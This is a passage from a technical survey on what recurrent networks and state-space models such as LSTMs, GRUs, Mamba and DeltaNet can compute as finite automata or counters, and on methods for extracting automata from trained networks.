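The GRU's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. If the test drew each letter's deviation uniformly from the whole numbers −2 to 2, about 20% of the strings belonged to aⁿbⁿ and about 4% to aⁿbⁿcⁿ. A program that rejects every string would then score about 80% on aⁿbⁿ and about 96% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, where it would beat the GRU.

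The networks' internal values also differed. On a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, the LSTM gave the wrong answer, but the value of one of its cells clearly rose during the a's and fell during the b's. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, it used two such cells, much as the counter machine uses two counters. Some of the GRU's units may have counted within a limited range, but their values changed erratically later in the string, and Weiss and colleagues found no clear counters.

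### Where floating-point counters stop

The whole numbers that a floating-point format can represent without gaps end at 2^p, where p is the number of significant binary digits. Rounding returns the next whole number to 2^p, as it does with 2^24 + 1 in the 32-bit format. A cell that counts in steps of 1 therefore stops at 2^p:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Highest count |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 24 | 16,777,216 |
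| 16-bit floating point | 11 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 |

The bfloat16 format also has 16 bits but uses more of them for the exponent, so it covers a wider range of magnitudes but represents a shorter run of consecutive whole numbers exactly. Suppose an LSTM with perfectly saturated gates stores its cell in bfloat16 and reads 300 a's. The count reaches 256 and stays there, so the last 44 a's have no effect. Each b then subtracts 1 as usual, and the count returns to 0 after 256 b's. The network therefore accepts a³⁰⁰b²⁵⁶ and rejects a³⁰⁰b³⁰⁰.

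The trained LSTM also failed just above n = 256, but for a different reason. Weiss and colleagues explain that its gates were not fully saturated, so it might, for instance, add 0.99 for each a and subtract only 0.98 for each b. With these figures, 0.01n remains in the cell after aⁿbⁿ, which reaches a whole count at n = 100. The real mismatch must have been smaller, since the network was correct up to 256. A positive remainder also explains why they observed the network rejecting aⁿbⁿ above 256 but, for a while, accepting aⁿbⁿ⁺¹, since the extra b removed roughly what was left over.

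An imperfect counter can therefore fail long before it reaches the limit set by the number format. To compare what architectures can count in principle, theorists assume perfect gates and no limit on the count.

### Saturated networks

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, made this idealization exact. He multiplies all of a network's parameters by a number N and lets N go to infinity. In the limit, every sigmoid gives 0 or 1 and every tanh gives −1 or 1. The result, which later papers call a saturated network, is a discrete machine whose possible configurations one can count:

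- A tanh network with k units has at most 2^k configurations, whatever the length of the input.
- Each unit of a GRU keeps its old value or takes the value −1 or 1, so a GRU also has a fixed number of configurations.
- An LSTM cell follows cₜ = acₜ₋₁ + b, where a is 0 or 1 and b is −1, 0 or 1. Each step can extend the range of possible values by at most one at each end. After n steps a cell has at most on the order of n values, and k cells have on the order of n^k.

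Saturated tanh networks and GRUs therefore recognize exactly the regular languages. Saturated LSTMs recognize every language that the simplified counter machines do, but cannot recognize palindromes because they too have only polynomially many configurations.

Merrill uses "bounded precision", the term that caused the contradiction, to mean that each value takes on the order of log n bits on an input of length n. A count up to n requires that many bits, so the number of bits grows with n. Nowak and colleagues include Weiss and colleagues among those who assume finite precision without specifying the arithmetic.

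The limit on bits does not by itself separate LSTMs from GRUs, because a value between −1 and 1 with log₂(n) bits can also take n different values. A GRU could therefore in principle store a count as a fraction. Saturation rules this out, since multiplying the parameters by a large N destroys any solution that depends on a gate's exact intermediate value. The ranking of the architectures therefore applies only to solutions that survive this scaling. Korsky and Berwick show that if precision is unlimited and networks need not be saturated, even a ReLU network with one hidden layer can store a stack in the digits of a number and recognize every context-free language, including the palindromes.

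Saturation is a reasonable but inexact guide to trained networks. Merrill proves that, for any chosen length, some finite weights make the network agree with its limit on all shorter strings. But he found that trained networks sometimes learn solutions that stop working in the limit, although noise during training seems to make such solutions harder to learn. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) presents saturation as a way to exclude representations that may be impractical or impossible to learn, and notes that the limit does not exist for every network.

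### Counts that affect the next step

Networks that can count still differ in how they can use a count. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) compares the LSTM with the quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), which updates its cells in the same way but computes its gates from only the last few input symbols. An LSTM's gates also depend on its previous hidden state, which lets them depend on whether a count is 0.

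An LSTM can add 1 to a cell for each a and subtract 1 for each b, but stop at 0. Its input gate closes when the next symbol is b and the previous output is 0. After i a's followed by j b's, the cell holds max(i − j, 0). A QRNN cannot do this. Merrill and colleagues prove it with weighted finite automata, which give each transition a number, multiply the numbers along each path and add up the products. Such automata can compute the hidden state of any saturated QRNN. But a weighted automaton with m states carries only m numbers from the a's to the b's, so a table of its outputs for all i and j has rank at most m. The table for the count that stops at 0 has infinite rank.

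| Saturated network | Configurations after n symbols | Can a count affect later updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh network, GRU | constant | has no unlimited counter |
| QRNN | polynomial in n | no |
| LSTM | polynomial in n | yes |

The difference matters for recognizing languages. A QRNN can recognize aⁿbⁿ if a classifier with two layers reads its final state: one cell counts a's minus b's, another counts how often an a follows a b, and the classifier checks that both are 0. But no classifier enables a QRNN with one layer to recognize strings that begin with aⁿbⁿ, for some n > 0, and continue in any way. Let j be much larger than the number of symbols that the gates can take into account, and compare these strings:

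- aʲbʲaʲbʲaʲbʲ
- aʲbʲ⁻¹aʲbʲ⁺¹aʲbʲ

Only the first string begins with equal numbers of a's and b's. The QRNN performs the same additions and subtractions on both strings, in a different order, and if it resets a cell along the way, it resets that cell again in the ending they share. It therefore reaches the same final state on both. An LSTM can record when its count returns to 0 and keep that record.

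Merrill and colleagues trained ordinary, unsaturated networks on strings of length 64 and tested them on lengths up to 2,048. They first reported that, even at length 64, a one-layer QRNN could not fully learn to recognize strings in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by less than 5, but later found that they had used a weaker kind of QRNN than intended. The intended kind, with a one-layer classifier, reached 100% accuracy at length 64, but its accuracy dropped earlier on longer strings than that of the other networks. The corrected results still fit the theory, since saturated QRNNs with such a classifier cannot recognize this language.

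The correction also shows why accuracy at the training length is weak evidence of counting. In a random string of 64 a's and b's, the number of a's minus the number of b's has a standard deviation of 8. An automaton that tracks differences from −24 to 24 therefore classifies nearly every such string correctly with about 50 states. At length 2,048 the standard deviation is about 45, so the difference often goes outside the range the automaton can track.

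Later surveys keep the main ranking. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (2020) places saturated LSTMs between the simplified counter machines and a broader class of counter machines. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes GRUs as in some ways only as powerful as Elman networks. Merrill had to clarify the upper limit for LSTMs. His first version called it the class of "real-time counter languages" without defining the term, and whether the claim holds depends on the definition. The revised version refers to languages that a machine can recognize with one step per symbol and on the order of log n bits of memory.

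### Choosing between the two descriptions

If an LSTM recognizes aⁿbⁿ with perfectly saturated gates and a bfloat16 cell, its minimal automaton has 514 states: 257 for the number of a's so far, from 0 to "256 or more", 256 for the number of b's still needed after the first b, and one for strings that it will reject whatever follows. With a 32-bit cell, the minimal automaton has 33,554,434 states. The counter machine has three states and one counter in both cases.

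Up to the highest count, the finite-state and counter descriptions give the same answers, but the counter description is more informative. It explains why a network trained on n up to 100 is also correct at 200, whereas a list of the transitions used in training doesn't cover longer strings. It also helps explain errors. If the network adds slightly more or less than it subtracts, the counter description predicts that its first mistake will be to accept one b too many.

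Above the highest count a network can reach, only the automaton description is correct. How soon the network gets there depends on the number format and the task. A bfloat16 counter that advances on every token stops within a few paragraphs of text, while a 32-bit counter lasts for almost 17 million tokens. A counter that tracks how deeply brackets are nested may never get near either limit, because the depth goes down as well as up.

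The counter description does not predict the trained GRUs' answers or the values of their units, even on short strings. Their minimal automata might be small or large, but one would have to find them from the networks' behaviour.

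## Which automata state-space models can be

Every finite-precision recurrent network is some finite automaton, but it does not follow that an architecture can be any automaton we like. Elman networks can, because Minsky's construction gives weights for every transition table. State-space models are more restricted because their update is linear in the hidden state. In Mamba and many related models the matrix A is also diagonal, so each number z in the hidden state has an update of its own,

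z → az + b,

which the other numbers in the same layer do not affect. The coefficients a and b depend on the layer's current input.

A state-space model can implement the parity automaton if a, the factor that multiplies its state at each step, can be −1. But Mamba computes a as an exponential, which is never negative. Whether this prevents Mamba from implementing parity depends on how repeated updates can change a state that takes only finitely many values.

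### The functions that strings define

Each input symbol of an automaton defines a function that maps every state to the next state. A string defines the function that applies its symbols' functions in order. The functions defined by all possible strings form the automaton's transition monoid. A monoid is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set. Grouping does not affect the result, and one element leaves every other unchanged when combined with it. In the transition monoid, the operation is applying one function after another, and the empty string defines the function that leaves every state unchanged.

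Each input string defines a function that maps every state of an automaton to the state it reaches after reading the string. An automaton with N states has at most N^N such functions, although there are infinitely many strings. The parity automaton has only two. Strings with an even number of 1s map each state to itself, and strings with an odd number swap the two states.

A flip-flop stores one bit. It has two states and three inputs: "store 0", "store 1" and "keep". Storing a bit erases the old one, and no later input can recover it. In the parity automaton, no information is lost, because a second 1 undoes the first. A monoid in which every element has an inverse is a group. The modular counter also gives a group. It has states 0 to m − 1 and adds 1 at each step, returning to 0 after m − 1. Parity is the case m = 2.

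In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a cascade of flip-flops and automata for simple groups can simulate any finite automaton, a result now called the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. A cascade is a series of automata in which each one's next move depends on the input symbol and on the states of the automata before it. Simple groups do not decompose further, much as prime numbers do not factor. They include the counters modulo a prime number and some groups in which the order of combining elements matters. The smallest of the latter is A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

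For example, two parity automata can count modulo 4. One flips at every 1, and the other flips at a 1 only if the first is in Odd when that 1 arrives. Starting from Even and Even, the pair passes through all four combinations and returns to the start at the fourth 1, like the last two digits of a binary count. No cascade of flip-flops and parity automata, of any length, can count modulo 3.

The layers of a deep recurrent network form a cascade, since each layer receives an input that depends on the layers below. Nowak and colleagues use this to reduce the question of what a network can recognize to that of which groups a single layer can contain.

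### Why non-negative multipliers rule out parity

A computer rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, so the update is really

f(z) = round(round(az) + b).

Suppose a ≥ 0 and z ≤ z′. Then az ≤ az′. Rounding can make two different numbers equal, but it never reverses their order. Adding b and rounding again also preserve the order, so f(z) ≤ f(z′). Nowak and colleagues prove this for standard floating-point arithmetic, excluding the error value "not a number", which cannot be ordered.

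When the model reads the same symbol repeatedly, a and b stay the same. If f(z) ≥ z, applying f to both sides gives f(f(z)) ≥ f(z), and repeating this shows that the sequence z, f(z), f(f(z)), … never decreases. Likewise, if f(z) ≤ z, the sequence never increases. The format contains finitely many values, so the sequence must eventually stay at one of them. It cannot alternate between two values, because it would have to both increase and decrease.

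For instance, with a = 1/2 and b = 1, a number that starts at 0 becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on. In 32-bit arithmetic it reaches 2 at the 25th step and stays there.

The argument extends to any number of layers. After enough 1s, every number in the lowest layer has settled. The next layer then receives the same input at every step, so its numbers settle as well, and so on up to the top. Therefore, for some k, the whole hidden state is the same after a string of k 1s as after a string of k + 1 1s. A parity recognizer must accept one of these strings and reject the other, so no diagonal model with non-negative multipliers recognizes parity in floating-point arithmetic.

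This proof concerns strings of every length, and k may be large. With a = b = 1 on each 1, the hidden state counts the 1s, and in 32-bit arithmetic it stops changing only when it reaches 16,777,216. Until then the state contains the information about parity, but the rest of the network has to extract it. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that this is hard to learn, because the output has to jump between two values each time the count increases by one. Trained models can therefore fail on parity at lengths where the proof does not rule out success.

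### Negative multipliers and integers that wrap around

A negative multiplier reverses the order of values, and applying it twice restores that order. When one symbol repeats, the sequence of every second value therefore settles, so the number ends up either constant or alternating between two values. Alternating is enough for parity, because multiplying by −1 involves no rounding error.

These layers cannot count modulo 3, even when many are stacked. Suppose the lower layers repeat every P steps while the model reads only 1s. Over those P steps, a number in the next layer goes through a fixed series of updates. Together, the updates either preserve or reverse the order of the number's possible values, so the number eventually repeats every P or 2P steps. The lowest layer has period 1 or 2, so every period in the network is a power of 2, whereas a counter modulo 3 needs a period divisible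 by 3. Nowak and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, because the only simple group these layers can supply is the two-element group of parity.

Integer arithmetic can make parity possible without negative multipliers. On much hardware, a p-bit unsigned integer that exceeds its maximum wraps around and continues from 0. With one bit, adding 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so addition no longer preserves order. In a four-bit example from Nowak and colleagues, the hidden state starts at 15 and each 1 in the input adds 8. Since 15 + 8 = 23 wraps around to 7, and 7 + 8 = 15, the state alternates between 15 and 7.

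A p-bit integer that goes up by 1 at each step has a period of 2^p, so one layer can count modulo 4 or 8, whereas a signed floating-point model needs several layers. Counting modulo 3 is still impossible. If the multiplier a is even, repeated multiplication erases the starting value and the number settles on a fixed value. If a is odd, the update is reversible. There are 2^(p−1) odd multipliers and 2^p possible values of the added term b, so the reversible updates form a group of 2^(2p−1) elements, in which every period is a power of 2.

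| Multipliers | Arithmetic | Periods of one layer under constant input | Parity | Counting modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| non-negative | floating point | 1 | no | no |
| any sign | floating point | 1 or 2 | yes | no |
| non-negative | p-bit integers that wrap around | powers of 2 up to 2^p | yes | no |

The last two rows describe the same class of languages if the number of layers is unlimited. Clamping preserves order, unlike wrapping around, so the proof that rules out parity applies to clamping.

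These results concern real multipliers. A complex multiplier can rotate a pair of numbers, so the order argument does not apply to it. In exact arithmetic, rotating by a third of a turn would give a counter modulo 3. But the multiplier's coordinates include √3/2, which a computer has to round, so whether the state still cycles with period 3 depends on the rounding.

### What non-negative models can recognize

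A non-negative multiplier still allows a flip-flop. The update replaces the old value with b when a = 0, and keeps the old value when a = 1 and b = 0. Cascades of flip-flops recognize exactly the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that can be built from individual symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without the operation "repeat any number of times".

A star-free language can contain repetition. For example, the language consisting of the empty string, 01, 0101, 010101 and so on is star-free, because a nonempty string belongs to it exactly when it begins with 0, ends with 1 and contains neither 00 nor 11. A regular language fails to be star-free exactly when recognizing it requires counting modulo some number, as recognizing parity does.

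In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved that finite-precision diagonal models with non-negative multipliers can recognize a regular language if and only if it is star-free. Mamba and all the other models they surveyed with input-dependent multipliers are models of this kind. They also proved that an earlier kind of model, which uses the same multipliers for every input symbol, cannot recognize parity even with negative multipliers.

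Sarrof and colleagues use "finite precision" in the same sense as Weiss and colleagues, so a count may grow forever, but their proof shows that the output the model computes from it converges. Nowak and colleagues object that the theorem fails for integers that wrap around, and that it was originally stated without its assumption of floating-point arithmetic. The objection is correct for hardware whose integers wrap around, but under the definition that Sarrof and colleagues use, no number can overflow, so none can wrap around.

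*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) makes the broader claim that no fixed-precision diagonal model recognizes the strings consisting of an even number of a's. A model with the multiplier −1 does recognize them, so the claim can hold only if such multipliers are excluded.

The training results of Sarrof and colleagues agree with their theorem. In one task, the model reads pairs of an instruction and a bit. After a "read" instruction, it must reproduce the bit that followed the last "write", however many "ignore" instructions came in between. A one-layer Mamba reached zero error after about 1,400 training steps. In earlier experiments by other researchers, an LSTM needed about 500 steps, and transformers still made occasional mistakes after 10,000.

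Mamba was trained on 18 regular languages, 11 of them star-free, with strings of up to 50 symbols. It learned all the star-free languages and remained accurate on strings of 51 to 100 symbols, but it did poorly on the other seven. LSTMs learned all 18. A string counts as correct only if the model predicts the possible next symbols at every position, so guessing scores close to zero.

The limit to star-free languages still allows properly nested brackets with a fixed maximum depth. Two-layer Mamba models trained on such strings of up to 700 symbols, with eight kinds of brackets and a maximum depth of 10, were almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400 symbols.

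### Matrices that mix the numbers

Some linear recurrent networks use matrices that are not diagonal, so that the numbers in a layer affect one another. DeltaNet, for example, multiplies its hidden state by a matrix of the Householder type, I − βkkᵀ, where I leaves every vector unchanged and k is a vector of length 1 that depends on the input. For a vector h, the result is

h − β(k·h)k.

This multiplies the component of h along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. Setting β = 1 erases that component, and setting β = 2 reverses it.

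The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so 1 − β is never negative. Grazzi and colleagues proved that this rules out parity, just as it does for diagonal models. They showed that a finite-precision linear network can recognize parity only if, for some input, the matrix in at least one layer has an eigenvalue that is negative or not a real number. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it keeps or reverses. Doubling β is enough for DeltaNet, because 1 − β then ranges from −1 to 1.

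This change helps DeltaNet more than it helps a diagonal model, because a reflection can swap two stored values. If k = (1/√2, −1/√2) and β = 2, then (p, q) becomes (q, p). Two swaps in a row can rotate three values. Swapping the first two entries of (p, q, r) and then the last two gives (q, r, p). Applying this rotation three times restores the original order, so the model can count modulo 3. Grazzi and colleagues proved that this task needs matrices that are not triangular, with nonzero entries on both sides of the diagonal. They also proved that networks whose matrices are products of Householder-type factors with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 can recognize every regular language.

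A DeltaNet layer applies only one such factor per token. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), one layer with the wider range can therefore follow sequences of swaps, but other rearrangements require more layers. The DeltaProduct architecture applies several factors per token. Any rearrangement of k objects takes at most k − 1 swaps, so four factors are enough for five objects.

The swaps have to be accurate. With β = 1.99 instead of 2, each swap also shrinks the difference between the two entries by 1%, and after 100 swaps only about 37% of it is left. The LSTM has a similar problem when its gates are not fully saturated. Even if a construction works for every length, training may not find weights that work for every length.

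Grazzi and colleagues trained diagonal models on parity with strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on 40 to 256 bits. Models with multipliers between 0 and 1 did no better than random guessing, while models with multipliers between −1 and 1 scored perfectly. They also used the wider range in versions of Mamba and DeltaNet with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which they trained on ordinary text. These performed about as well as the originals, and DeltaNet became better at predicting code and mathematics. Being unable to compute parity therefore seems to do a language model little harm on most text.

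*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists RWKV-7 with DeltaNet among the linear networks whose more complex matrices let them track states that diagonal models cannot. The xLSTM combines linear layers with nonlinear ones called sLSTM. According to Grazzi and colleagues, the sLSTM, like the older LSTM, can track the state of any finite automaton. The linear layers use a form of diagonal matrix, so the xLSTM gets this ability from its nonlinear layers, which are the ones that are hard to run in parallel.

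### The illusion of state

A different limit comes from complexity theory. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) argues that Mamba and the early state-space model S4 cannot track states much better than transformers can. Its standard task is to compose rearrangements, such as working out where a given ball ends up after a series of swaps among five balls. The paper shows that following chess moves is at least as hard if the notation gives only the starting and target squares.

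Their theorem allows precision to grow with the logarithm of the text length, so it covers models that are not single finite automata. It relates two classes of problems:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, if the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input and a gate may test whether at least some number of its inputs are on.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

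Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Composing a sequence of rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if the two classes differ, no model whose computation stays within TC⁰ can solve this problem for sequences of every length.

Merrill and colleagues show that S4 and Mamba stay within TC⁰ by writing the hidden state as a sum of contributions from all the symbols read so far, each multiplied by the matrices of all later steps. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so the products are its powers. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so computing their products only requires multiplying ordinary numbers. Circuits of fixed depth can compute both kinds of product and add up the results. The argument does not work for products of many different full matrices.

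The theorem does not rule out parity, which lies in TC⁰. The order argument therefore excludes more for diagonal models with real multipliers and fixed precision, and it does not rely on a conjecture. Such models cannot even track all rearrangements of three objects, because a cyclic rearrangement of three objects has period 3.

Merrill and colleagues trained models on three groups of 60 elements each: A₅, addition modulo 60, and a group that combines rearrangements of four objects with a counter modulo 5. After each element in a sequence, the model had to give the combined result so far. They recorded how many layers each model needed to get more than 90% of test sequences entirely right, for lengths up to about 20. An ordinary recurrent network needed one layer at every length. On the two groups in which order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew.

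Only the result on A₅ follows from the theorem, because the other group in which order matters lies within TC⁰. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the models may be unable to represent a solution with a fixed number of layers, or that training may fail to find one. For Mamba at fixed precision, the period argument supports the first explanation, since the task includes counting modulo 3 and 5. But the same argument also rules out addition modulo 60, for which they do not report the same growth. At these lengths, a model can add up the numbers and find the remainder at the output, because 20 numbers below 60 sum to less than 1,200. No such sum gives the answer when order matters.

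They also tested a linear model that can choose any matrix at each step, and it needed only one layer for all three groups. The matrix for each symbol can hold that symbol's transition table, with a 1 wherever one state leads to another and 0 elsewhere, while the hidden state has a 1 at the current state. This may take more memory than a nonlinear network needs. Zubić and colleagues prove that the hidden state needs B − 1 numbers if one exact linear update with a constant term must be able to carry out any transition table on B states. In principle, log₂(B) bits are enough to distinguish the states.

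### The objection about evaluation order

The long sum equals the step-by-step recurrence in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and assume the difference is negligible. Nowak and colleagues object that the theorem about S4 therefore analyses a computation over the whole text, not a recurrence that finishes each update before starting the next. Their clamped update looks linear and uses a fixed matrix, as S4 does, but it can simulate any finite automaton, including one that composes rearrangements of five objects.

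The paper's appendix describes the disagreement more mildly, as only an apparent contradiction, because the earlier theorem assumes an update that stays linear and clamping makes the update nonlinear. The appendix also says that the theorem does assume a proper step-by-step order, which contradicts the main text. On either reading, the theorem does not apply to every program that implements a linear formula.

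The objection matters most for models with full matrices. The order argument still holds for Mamba in floating-point arithmetic, because it already includes the rounding at every step. The objection also does not explain the experiments, since Nowak and colleagues prove only that suitable weights and clamps exist, not that training would find them.

### Newer architectures

Designers have since made updates more flexible while trying to keep computation fast. *M²RNN* (2026) returns to a nonlinear recurrence, with a matrix as its hidden state. It also describes an alternative by Terzić and colleagues that uses sparse matrices and still allows a parallel scan. *Yggdrasil* (2026) claims to represent every finite automaton with layers that select one transition per step from a stored collection.

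Not all recent language models have adopted such changes. Qwen3-Next combines attention layers with recurrent layers, which Steifer (2026) describes in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* as a DeltaNet with positive gates. He notes that negative eigenvalues would let such layers track parity directly.

Linear and nonlinear networks that can both represent every finite automaton can also perform differently on tests that resemble real text. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned rearrangement tasks into short programs that swap variables and occasionally print their values. Linear networks capable of state tracking did well, while transformers failed. But a program's text does not always show which action it takes, for example when the action depends on a value missing from the text. The network then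 has to track several possible states until a printed value shows which one is correct, and in this setting linear networks could do worse than nonlinear ones.

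## Extracting automata from trained networks

Results about an architecture show what some choice of weights can do, but not which automaton a particular trained network implements. For a small network, one can list the hidden states. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) does this for networks trained on parity. It treats every hidden vector the network reaches as a state and finds the transitions by recording which vector each input symbol leads to from each state.

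Larger networks have far too many states to list. The example network with 3,200 bits of hidden state has up to about 10^963, since two vectors count as different states even if they differ only in the last digit of one number. Extraction methods therefore look for a smaller automaton whose outputs match the network's exactly or nearly. They differ mainly in the rule for merging hidden states.

A toy network makes them easier to compare. It reads 0s and 1s and accepts a string if the number of 1s is a multiple of 3. Its hidden state is a single number between −1 and 1. This number is −0.8, 0.2 or 0.7 if the count of 1s so far has remainder 0, 1 or 2 after division by 3, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged.

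### Dividing each dimension into intervals

Recurrent networks and automata both move from state to state one symbol at a time, a parallel that the groups of Axel Cleeremans and C. Lee Giles pointed out in 1989. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Giles's group proposed the first extraction method in 1991 and 1992. The method clusters similar hidden states and treats each cluster as one state of an automaton. It assumes that a well-trained network gives nearby hidden states to input histories that lead to the same state of the target automaton, and distant hidden states to histories that lead to different ones.

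Giles's group used second-order networks, whose units add up products of old hidden values and input values:

hᵢ(t+1) = g(Σ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ(t) xₖ(t))

Here g is the sigmoid function and the sum runs over all j and k. The input vector has a 1 for the current symbol and 0 elsewhere, so only that symbol's weights affect the result. The network therefore has a separate weight matrix for each symbol, much as a transition table has a separate column for each.

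In 1996 Christian Omlin and Giles published a systematic version of the method:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With D units, this divides the space of hidden states into q^D cells.
2. Start with the cell that contains h₀, and keep h₀ as its representative.
3. Apply the network's update to the representative once for each input symbol. The cell that contains the result is the next state for that symbol.
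4. If that cell is new, keep the result as its representative and repeat step 3 for it later. Stop when no new cells appear.
5. Mark a cell as accepting if the network accepts its representative, and reduce the automaton to its minimal form.

Steps 2 to 4 are a breadth-first search, which explores all cells reachable with one symbol before those that need two, and so on.

With q = 2, the toy network's cells run from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1. The search starts at −0.8 in the lower cell. Reading a 1 moves the state to 0.2, which becomes the representative of the upper cell. Another 1 moves it to 0.7, which is also in the upper cell, so the search records a transition from the upper cell to itself on 1. The extracted automaton accepts only strings without 1s, although the network accepts 111. With q = 4, the three values fall into three different cells and the extraction is correct.

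Marzouk (2020) notes in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* that there is no known way to choose q in advance, so researchers try several values. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units. If q = 2, the networks of 8 hidden units that Omlin and Giles worked with have 256 cells, and a network of 100 hidden units has about 10^30 cells.

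Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried interval division with q = 2 on GRUs and LSTMs with hidden sizes from 50 to 500. The target automata had only 5 or 10 states. After 1,000 seconds, the search had not finished for any network and had often produced more than 60,000 states. These partial automata could process hardly any strings of length 1,000 because they lacked the necessary transitions. On the strings they could process, they often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time, but this may only be because nearly every vector had its own cell.

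### Clustering the hidden states

A network visits only a small part of its space of hidden states, so one can record the vectors it produces and group them into clusters. The usual method is k-means. It starts with K centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton.

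In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) counted, for each cluster and symbol, how often the network moved to each cluster, and kept only the most frequent move as the automaton's transition. They then reduced the automaton to its minimal form.

If K is too small, histories that should be separate end up in one cluster. For the toy network, K = 2 puts 0.2 and 0.7 together. Reading a 1 then sometimes keeps the network in the merged cluster and sometimes moves it to −0.8, so a deterministic network appears nondeterministic. The majority vote doesn't help, because the network can only leave 0.7 after arriving there from 0.2, which makes moves within the cluster at least as frequent as moves out of it. Unless there is a tie, the vote produces the same wrong automaton as interval division with q = 2.

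Marzouk describes the usual remedy, which is to choose a large K and let minimization merge the surplus states. This works if the surplus clusters divide histories of the same kind, but minimization cannot separate histories that clustering has already put together.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on second-order networks trained on the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages that most work on extraction uses as a benchmark:

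| Grammar | Accepted strings | States of the minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s comes directly before an odd run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no three 0s in a row | 4 |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any part may be missing | 5 |

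In 1994 John Kolen objected that tiny differences between hidden states can grow exponentially, making the extracted automaton depend on the network's starting vector. Wang and colleagues trained networks from random starting vectors and found that the choice of vector had very little effect on the automata. In most cases the automaton was as accurate as the network, and on long strings it was sometimes more accurate. A network's hidden state can drift over many steps, while an automaton is always in exactly one of its states. An automaton that is more accurate than its network describes the target language better than it describes the network.

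Clusters also need not be stable fixed points. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes networks that imitate probabilistic automata and linger in several distinct regions of state space. Without input, these networks have only one fixed point. Random input keeps them moving from one region to the next.

### The L* algorithm

Instead of looking inside the network, one can learn the automaton from its answers. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a regular language from a teacher who answers two kinds of questions:

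- A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the language. If it doesn't, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a string on which the two disagree.

L* records the teacher's answers in a table whose rows stand for histories and whose columns stand for continuations. Each entry is the answer for the row's history followed by the column's continuation. Two histories with different rows are inequivalent in the sense of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, so they must lead to different states.

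For parity, the table begins with the empty history as its only state and the empty continuation as its only column. The algorithm asks about the empty string and about 0 and 1, which extend it by one symbol. The teacher accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1. No state has the row of 1 yet, so 1 becomes a second state, and the algorithm also asks about 10 and 11:

| History | Answer | What L* concludes |
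|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | first state (Even) |
| 1 | reject | second state (Odd), which Even reaches on 1 |
| 0 | accept | Even stays in Even on 0 |
| 10 | reject | Odd stays in Odd on 0 |
| 11 | accept | Odd moves to Even on 1 |

Every extension now has the same row as one of the two states, so the table specifies a complete automaton. L* proposes it, and the teacher confirms it. Learning parity took five membership queries and one equivalence query.

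The toy network's language requires a counterexample. The answers for the empty string, 0, 1 and 10 are the same as for parity, but 11 is rejected. L* concludes that a 1 leaves the second state unchanged and proposes the automaton that accepts only strings without 1s. The teacher replies with 111, which the language contains. The histories 1 and 11 had the same row, yet a further 1 gives different answers after them, so L* adds the continuation 1 as a column:

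| History | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject |
| 11 | reject | accept |

The three rows differ, so 11 becomes a third state. The history 111 has the same row as the empty history, which completes the cycle, and the next proposal is correct.

If the minimal automaton has n states, L* never proposes an automaton with more than n, because the states it proposes represent mutually inequivalent histories. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries.

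### Using a network as the teacher

To answer a membership query, one runs the trained network on the string and sees whether it accepts. Equivalence queries are much harder. Marzouk cites a theorem that any two different k-state minimal automata disagree on some string of at most 2k − 1 symbols. For 10 states and an alphabet of three symbols, there are already more than a billion strings of length 19. An exhaustive comparison is impossible for a network whose minimal automaton may have an enormous number of states.

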